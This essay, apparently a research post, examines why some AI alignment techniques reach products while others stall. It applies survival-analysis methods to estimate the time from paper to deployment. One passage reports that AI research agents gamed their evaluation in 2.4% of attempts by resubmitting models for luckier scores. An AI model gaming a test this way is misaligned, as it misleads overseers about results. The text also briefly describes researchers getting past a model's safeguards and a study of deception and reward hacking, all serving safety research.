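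A defender of the claim could reply that the safeguards made the product possible. Anthropic writes that holding Fable 5 back until it had better classifiers would have delayed the release by weeks or months. On this view, the classifiers were a benefit because the alternative was no Fable 5 at all, even though they made it a worse product than an unguarded version. This reply makes the claim hard to test, because any safeguard that a company considers necessary for a launch would then count as improving the product.

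### Pressure and inconvenience

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris offers a different account, in which a company uses a reliable alignment technique if the pressure to use it exceeds the inconvenience. The pressure can come from the company's own leaders and employees. A technique can be inconvenient even if it does not make the model worse. For example, it may need unfamiliar software or work that the company is bad at, such as managing human raters.

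Shlegeris distinguishes companies that don't care from companies that care somewhat but find a technique too inconvenient. He expects the second kind to be more common, because he would be surprised if a company refused an easy measure against a catastrophic risk. He treats techniques that make a model uncompetitive as a separate case, where even strong pressure may not be enough to get them adopted.

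The negative-tax argument considers only what a technique does for the product, so it can't easily explain a safeguard that a company adopts under pressure. In June 2026, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 three days after its release because Amazon researchers had found a way around its safeguards, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic found that several weaker models could do everything the researchers had got Fable 5 to do. It still trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but flagged harmless coding requests more often. By Anthropic's account, the safety gain was small and the product got worse, so government pressure best explains why it added the classifier.

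What could revive a stalled technique depends on why it stalled. If companies don't care, someone has to pressure them. If the technique is inconvenient, researchers can make it easier to use. AI feedback did this for RLHF by removing the need to collect new human labels whenever the goal changed. If the technique makes models less capable, researchers can reduce that loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that safety training damages a model's reasoning less if the examples are first rewritten to resemble the model's own output. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this raised average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% with one set of safety examples and 21.2% with another.

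Neither account fully explains why rerouting stalled. The method itself was convenient, but retesting a frontier model afterwards would not be. Companies may also have doubted that rerouting worked, which Shlegeris's model doesn't account for because it assumes a reliable technique.

### Why five pairs can't establish a rule

Anyone who scores these pairs today already knows which technique was adopted. Ratings of fit are especially prone to hindsight bias, because people get used to whatever a company has adopted. RMU is a short fine-tuning run on a finished model, so someone who didn't know the outcome might well have rated it a better fit than filtering.

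Some of the advantages in the table may be results of adoption rather than causes of it. Before Anthropic improved its first classifier prototype, a fair comparison would have favored rerouting on both cost and usefulness. RLHF also got easier after it was adopted. Leike estimates that OpenAI could later do in three months what had taken nine for GPT-3.

Five pairs are also too few to show which of the six features matter. If none mattered and each was equally likely to favour either member of a pair, a given feature would favour the adopted technique in all five pairs 3% of the time (1/2⁵). If the six features were also independent, at least one would do so 17% of the time. If RMU counts as the better fit, fit favours the adopted technique in four of the five pairs, and at least one of six irrelevant features would do at least that well 71% of the time.

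Pairing one success with one failure also biases the comparison, because it leaves out techniques that fitted well but failed along with all their rivals.

### A fairer test

A better test would compare old and new methods on the same model, with the same target failures and the same budget. Judges would score each method's fit and cost before seeing its results. Researchers would measure safety on tests that the methods' developers had never seen, count wrongful refusals, and let attackers adapt to each method. They would then train the model further to see whether the protection lasts. To avoid hindsight bias, they could also score newly published techniques now and check in a few years which ones AI developers had adopted.

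*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, partly addresses this question. It describes AI agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, that invented and tested training methods for ten alignment failures. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, described each method in writing before trying it, and shared their results. Every method got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.

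The agents worked on open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Three to five benchmarks measured each failure, and a method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. The researchers combined these scores with a geometric mean, which gives a lower result when progress is uneven. Closing 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks gives 40%, and making no progress on one of them gives zero. The researchers rejected any method that caused a statistically clear loss in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

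| Failure | Share of the gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% |
| Deception | 82% |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | 67% |
| Social bias | 60% |
| Privacy violation | 57% |
| Power seeking | 41% |
| Hallucination | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% |
| Sycophancy (caving in to the user's beliefs) | 26% |

The top method for each failure also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 experienced researchers, who spent up to eight hours on each idea and covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method won on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after a test, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

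In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. The best version, trained on about 2,400 examples, scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The audit covered only the ten failures that Sonnet was trying to fix.

The test for lost ability had so few questions that a score usually had to fall by more than about 11 to 13 points before the researchers rejected a method. All ten winning methods made the model worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The tradeoff is clearer with refusals. In a week-long run on a 32-billion-parameter model, the best method that passed every check scored 21.6, while one that made the model refuse more harmless requests scored 48.0. The researchers rejected 73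 versions in that run, 69 of which refused too much. A large negative tax is evidently hard to find, even for agents that try hundreds of methods.

The study's equal budgets, hidden benchmarks and checks on ability make it close to a fair test. But the agents chose their own methods and mostly settled on one approach per failure, so the study doesn't compare a fixed list of old and new techniques. On power seeking, 95% of their methods trained on preferred and rejected answers. The study also used different models for different failures, its short training time made reinforcement learning rare, and nobody checked whether the gains would survive long training on other tasks. The agents cheated in 2.4% of their 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score, though none of the reported methods came from cheating.

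Chen and colleagues' experiment would need only modest changes to include the stalled techniques. In 30 of their runs, they gave the agents a human researcher's idea and told them to implement it faithfully before improving it. They could do the same with rerouting, RMU or step scores. The agents would have to keep the central idea, which the original instructions let them abandon. The researchers would report results for the faithful and improved versions separately. Running five agents for 48 hours at roughly $4 an hour each would cost about $960, not counting the GPUs.

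## How stalled techniques change estimates of the time from paper to deployment

Direct preference optimisation reached Llama 3 in fourteen months, RLHF took about five years to be deployed, and linear probes took more than nine. A funder who wants a new alignment technique in products within three years might use the average, about five years, to estimate how long adoption takes when it happens. The average doesn't measure how likely adoption is, because it leaves out rerouting, unlearning and the other stalled techniques, which have no adoption date.

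Medical researchers have faced this problem for longer and with far more data. A 2025 article, *So what*, reports that five cancer control practices that doctors had adopted, including mammography and HPV vaccination, took an average of 15 years to go from publication to use. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* (Ioannidis, 2006) describes a study that instead followed 101 papers chosen because they clearly promised a major clinical application. The papers appeared in leading journals between 1979 and 1983. By 2003, 27 of the promised technologies had been tested in a published randomised trial, five were in licensed use, and only one was in wide use.

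*Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024) reviews 367 treatments first tested on animals. Those that won regulatory approval took a median of 10 years from the first animal study. But among treatments whose first animal study was more than 10 years old, only 5% had been approved. Ineichen and colleagues couldn't calculate a median for the whole group even for reaching a first human study, an easier step than approval, because fewer than half the treatments had reached one.

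### Counting the techniques that are still waiting

An unadopted technique's present age is a lower limit on its time from paper to deployment. Statisticians call such a case right-censored, because the true value lies to the right of the last observation on a timeline. Charniga, Park and colleagues (2024) warn in *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* that leaving out right-censored cases makes a delay look shorter than it is.

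The usual way to include them is the Kaplan–Meier estimate. At each age when an adoption occurs, it compares the number of adoptions with the number of techniques that were still unadopted and under observation just before. The estimated share still unadopted at age t is

S(t) = Π (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ)

where dᵢ is the number of techniques adopted at age tᵢ, nᵢ is the number still in the count just before that age, and the product runs over every adoption age up to t. An unadopted technique counts in nᵢ for as long as anyone has observed it, then drops out.

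In this illustrative example, five techniques reached products 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 5 years after publication. Five others, published 2.5, 2.75, 4, 7 and 26 years ago, have not. The lags for the first five are invented, but the ages of the others are close to those of the five stalled cases.

| Years since publication | Techniques still in the count | Adopted at this age | Share still unadopted afterwards |
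|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 8 | 1 | 70% |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 56% |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 37% |

After the adoption at two years, seven techniques remain. Two of them are less than three years old, so the three-year calculation leaves them out and uses the other five. One of those five was adopted at three years, which reduces the unadopted share by a fifth, from 70% to 56%.

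The median lag from paper to deployment is 2 years among the adopted techniques. The Kaplan–Meier median, which also takes the unadopted techniques into account, is 5 years. That is the age at which the unadopted share first falls to half or less, and 37% are still unadopted after it.

Ten techniques are too few for a precise estimate. The last step of the calculation uses only three of them, and one standard method gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7% to 70% for the 37% figure. The five-year median is therefore also uncertain, though the calculation does use all ten techniques.

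### When a technique has been replaced

Kaplan–Meier assumes that a technique leaving the count is as likely to be deployed later as techniques of the same age that stay in. In the example, the two youngest techniques leave only because they are young, so the assumption is reasonable if developers might still adopt them. It fails if developers already use something else for the same purpose. A company that has spent two years improving its classifiers is much less likely to adopt rerouting than a company that has neither classifiers nor rerouting.

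Replacement is a competing event, meaning one that prevents the event being studied or makes it less likely. *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* (Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2004) gives the example of a breast cancer patient who has her ovaries removed as a precaution. It would be a mistake to count her as someone who hasn't developed ovarian cancer yet, because the operation has greatly reduced her risk.

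The corrected method has two steps. The first is to calculate the share of techniques that have been neither adopted nor replaced just before each adoption. The second is to multiply that share by the fraction of remaining techniques adopted at that age, then add up the results. If developers had permanently replaced all five unadopted techniques at their present ages, the sums would be:

| Years since publication | Neither adopted nor replaced just before | Fraction adopted at this age | Added to the chance of adoption |
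|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 1/10 | 10% |
| 1 | 90% | 1/9 | 10% |
| 2 | 80% | 1/8 | 10% |
| 3 | 50% | 1/5 | 10% |
| 5 | 30% | 1/3 | 10% |

The total is 50%, which is correct because five of the ten techniques are adopted and the other five never can be. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of adoption within five years was higher, at 63%, because the method assumes that the replaced techniques would later be adopted at the same rate as those still in the count.

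The error can be large in real data. Satagopan and colleagues studied 755 people with Fanconi anaemia, an inherited disease that raises the risk of blood cancer and early death. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of the chance of blood cancer by age 40 was 47.8%. Counting deaths as a competing event reduced it to 31.8%, because 199 patients had died without developing the cancer. The same correction changed the 15-year estimate from 18.6% to 17.6% in a group of breast cancer patients, of whom only 25 of 305 had died of something else.

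For alignment techniques, the hard part is deciding what counts as a permanent stall. Nobody can observe when a replaced technique would have been adopted if its rival had never existed. As *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* points out, this makes it impossible to test whether the two outcomes, here adoption and replacement, are independent. The 63% is better read as an estimate of adoption within five years in an imagined world where nothing is ever replaced, and the 50% as an estimate of eventual adoption if every unadopted technique has lost its chance for good.

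### "Never" and "not yet"

A long period without adoptions doesn't show that the remaining techniques will never be deployed. Yuen and Musta (2026), in *Testing for Sufficient Follow‐Up in Survival Data With a Cure Fraction*, explain that when observation stops, a case in which the event can never happen looks the same as one in which it hasn't happened yet. They suggest treating the observation period as long enough if cases that will eventually have the event have only a very small chance, such as 1%, of having it after the period ends. Nobody can say the chance is that small for alignment techniques, since linear probes took more than nine years to reach deployment and most of the stalled techniques are younger than that.

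Putter and Andersen (2026), in *No cure for cure models*, show that a flat curve can be badly misleading. They simulated 5,000 cases, all of which would eventually have the event, but in waves with almost no events between them. With two to three years of observation, the curve flattened, the observation period passed standard tests of whether it was long enough, and a fitted model estimated that about 55% of cases would never have the event. With six to seven years, the same analysis still gave about 25%.

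Developers may adopt alignment techniques in waves. They changed their methods when they moved to chatbots, and again when they built reasoning models and agents. If so, an estimate made between two of these changes would understate the chance that unadopted techniques will eventually be deployed.

Putter and Andersen recommend recording what happened to the cases that didn't have the event being studied. A leukaemia patient who never relapses, for example, may have been cured or may have died of something else. For a stalled technique, this would mean recording whether developers tested and rejected it, chose a rival or never tried it.

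### What renaming and revival do to the estimate

Reclassifying one technique can change the average a great deal. If an analyst decides that the 26-year-old technique was adopted under another name after 22 years, the mean among adopted techniques rises from 2.3 to 5.6 years. Inverse reinforcement learning is such a case if RLHF counts as the same idea.

Suppose instead that the analyst returns the seven-year-old technique to the unadopted group and repeats the study two years later. In one version, the only change is that the unadopted techniques are two years older. In the other, a developer has also revived that technique, nine years after its publication.

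| Version | Mean among adopted | Median among adopted | Kaplan–Meier median | Unadopted at end of curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.3 years | 2 years | 5 years | 37% |
| Oldest technique counted as renamed at 22 years | 5.6 years | 2.5 years | 5 years | 0% |
| Two years later, no revival | 2.3 years | 2 years | 5 years | 45% |
| Two years later, one revival at nine years | 3.4 years | 2.5 years | 5 years | 22.5% |

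The Kaplan–Meier median stays at five years throughout because none of these changes adds or removes an adoption in the first five years. The end of the curve is much less stable. It drops to zero in the second row because the renamed technique was the only one left in the count when it was adopted at 22 years, which made the adoption rate at that point 100%. This does not mean that every technique is adopted within 22 years.

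After two more years, the unadopted share rises from 37% to 45%, even though no technique has failed in that time. The younger techniques have now gone longer without adoption, which makes early adoption look less common. The revival then halves the unadopted share, because only two techniques had been observed for nine years and one of them was adopted.

The original analysis counted the seven-year-old technique as not yet deployed, so the revival doesn't require a correction. If the analysis had counted the technique as permanently replaced, an analyst would now have to change its status.

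Drug research has a version of the renaming problem. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a 2026 review of treatments tested on rodents with acute injuries, classified 83 drugs that had gone on to human trials. Regulators had approved 7 of them for the injury in question and another 29, such as statins, for other conditions. The success rate is 8% if only the first group counts and 43% if both do. Both rates are correct, so readers need to know which one an estimate uses. Analysts should also decide how to count renamed techniques before calculating any lags, because someone who has seen the results can pick the definition that gives the average they prefer.

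### When to start the clock

*The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 papers on delays in medical research and found that few were comparable. Some measured the delay from a discovery, others from a patent or from ethical approval for a trial. Some stopped measuring when a guideline appeared, whether or not doctors followed it. Three sources estimated 17 years, though they measured different parts of the process. Morris and colleagues suspected that the estimates agreed partly because records of longer delays are hard to find, which limits how long a delay they can show.

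First publication is a strange starting point for inverse reinforcement learning, which is twenty years older than GPT-3. No developer could have used it in a large language model in 2005. If the lag were measured from GPT-3's release in 2020, the renamed adoption would have a lag of about 2 years instead of 22. The mean among adopted techniques in the example would then fall from 5.6 years to about 2.3, which cancels the whole effect of the renaming.

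Time since publication measures the whole delay, while time since the first suitable model measures only the part when developers could have used the technique. Both are useful, but a planner with a new technique for existing models needs the second measure.

Some lags are negative because deployment came before the paper. OpenAI released o1 before it published deliberative alignment, the method it credits for the model's safety results. Similarly, in medicine, Ineichen and colleagues found that for 31% of the treatments that reached a human study, the first published animal study came after the human one. Companies often publish a method only after using it, so their negative and very short lags are a poor guide to how long an outside researcher would wait for deployment.

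### Why recent techniques look fast

A list of techniques compiled from the system cards of current models can include a technique published in 2025 only if a developer adopted it within two years. Techniques from the same year that take longer to be adopted are missing. Charniga and colleagues call this right truncation. It differs from right-censoring, in which the analyst knows that the unadopted cases exist.

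Truncation lowers the estimated lag more when a field is growing, because recent papers then outnumber old ones. Suppose that developers eventually adopt every technique, half of them after one year and half after five, so the true mean is three years. Researchers publish 10 techniques in 2021 and double their output every year until 2025, when they publish 160. By the end of 2026, developers have adopted all 155 of the techniques that take one year, but only 5 of those that take five years, all from 2021. The mean lag among adopted techniques is therefore 1.1 years. If researchers had published 10 techniques every year, it would have been 1.7 years, still far below the true mean.

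Charniga and colleagues recommend selecting cases that began in the same period and following them forward. For alignment, that means listing the techniques published in 2021, whether or not anyone used them, and recording what became of each.

### Secret use and abandoned use

A developer's announcement gives only the latest possible date of adoption. Google disclosed in January 2026 that it had deployed probes in Gemini, so the lag for probes was at most the time from the 2016 paper to that disclosure. Statisticians call this left-censoring. If an earlier document had stated that Google was not yet using probes, adoption would fall between two known dates, which is interval-censoring. Statistical methods can handle both cases, but only if the analyst records a range instead of a single date.

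Undisclosed use is harder to deal with, because the analyst puts the technique in the wrong group. Suppose a developer secretly adopted the 2.5-year-old technique in the example one year after publication. With the correct status, the Kaplan–Meier median would be 3 years instead of 5. Because a single case can change the estimate this much, an honest analysis would report the result with and without doubtful cases such as rerouting.

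Time to first deployment counts a technique as a success from the day it enters a product, even if the developer removes it a week later. For reversed techniques, such as Fable 5's two-day safeguard and Anthropic's training on imitation blackmail dilemmas, the analyst should record an exit date as well as an entry date. The analyst could then report both the share of techniques ever adopted and the share in use on a given day. In the example, these would be 50% and 40% if a developer had dropped one of the five adopted techniques.

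Early adoption may also be a mistake, since a short lag is good only if the technique works. Morris and colleagues mention that doctors widely gave heart attack patients lidocaine as a preventive treatment for 25 years without evidence that it worked.

### What to ask for when time is short

The planner may have little time to get a technique into use. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites forecasts for the "takeoff period", a stretch of very rapid AI progress, with medians from 9 to 18 months and 90th percentiles from 3.6 to 15.5 years. A technique would have to enter use before or during that period to help.

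The average lag is a poor guide to whether a new technique will be deployed by a given date. In the example, the mean among adopted techniques is 2.3 years, which suggests that a new technique would miss an 18-month deadline and meet a three-year one. The chances of adoption by those dates lead to a different conclusion.

| Deadline after publication | Adopted, if the others can still be adopted | Adopted, if the others have been replaced |
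|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 20% | 20% |
| 18 months | 20% | 20% |
| 3 years | 44% | 40% |
| 5 years | 63% | 50% |

One technique in five reaches frontier deployment within 18 months of publication, and more than half take longer than three years or never reach it. Estimates based on the average time were therefore too low for the chance of deployment within 18 months and too high for the chance within three years.

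A planner could also choose the wrong technique by comparing average lags. Suppose two techniques would be equally useful. Technique A has an 80% chance of eventual adoption and takes four years on average when adopted, while technique B has a 20% chance and takes one year. If A's chance of adoption within five years is 60%, a planner with that much time should prefer A, even though B's average lag is shorter. A planner with only 18 months should prefer B if its chance of adoption by then is 18% and A's is 5%.

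The deadline has to include the time needed for the research, since the table counts time from publication. For a technique that already exists, the planner should ask for the chance of adoption given that it hasn't been adopted yet. In the Kaplan–Meier version of the example, a technique still unadopted at four years has a one in three chance of adoption by the end of its fifth year. That figure comes from only three techniques, so the planner should also ask for the sample size.

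Overall rates can hide large differences between groups. Ioannidis reports that the promising medical findings were ten times as likely to reach human testing if an author of the original paper worked in industry. Records of alignment techniques are too sparse to show whether a similar gap exists between those developed inside AI companies and those developed outside, but a planner should at least ask for separate estimates for the two groups.

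In an emergency, deployment may also be faster than past lags suggest. A 2020 commentary, *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application*, discusses how the usual 17 years from research to use might shrink to 17 months for a vaccine. Developers facing a serious AI incident might similarly take only weeks to adopt a technique they had ignored for years. They could do so only if the technique was already usable, so a planner who expects an emergency has a reason to fund techniques that developers don't yet want.

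*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that even very incomplete research can be worth doing. Future AI researchers could finish it, and without it people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to work on. This is a good objection to dropping every slow project. A planner who accepts the argument should still estimate how likely the AI researchers are to finish the work and how likely a developer is to use it before the deadline.

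Nobody appears to have collected the data needed for a real estimate of the time from paper to deployment. The 521 contributions in *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI* would be a reasonable place to start, because the list includes work whether or not a developer used it. Someone would first have to remove the many entries that aren't deployable techniques, such as benchmarks and theoretical papers. They would then record when each remaining technique was published, the range of dates in which it was first used, if any, whether it was later replaced or dropped, and how strong the evidence is. The oldest entries are from 2019, so even a complete record couldn't yet show how often developers adopt a technique after nine years, as Google did with linear probes.
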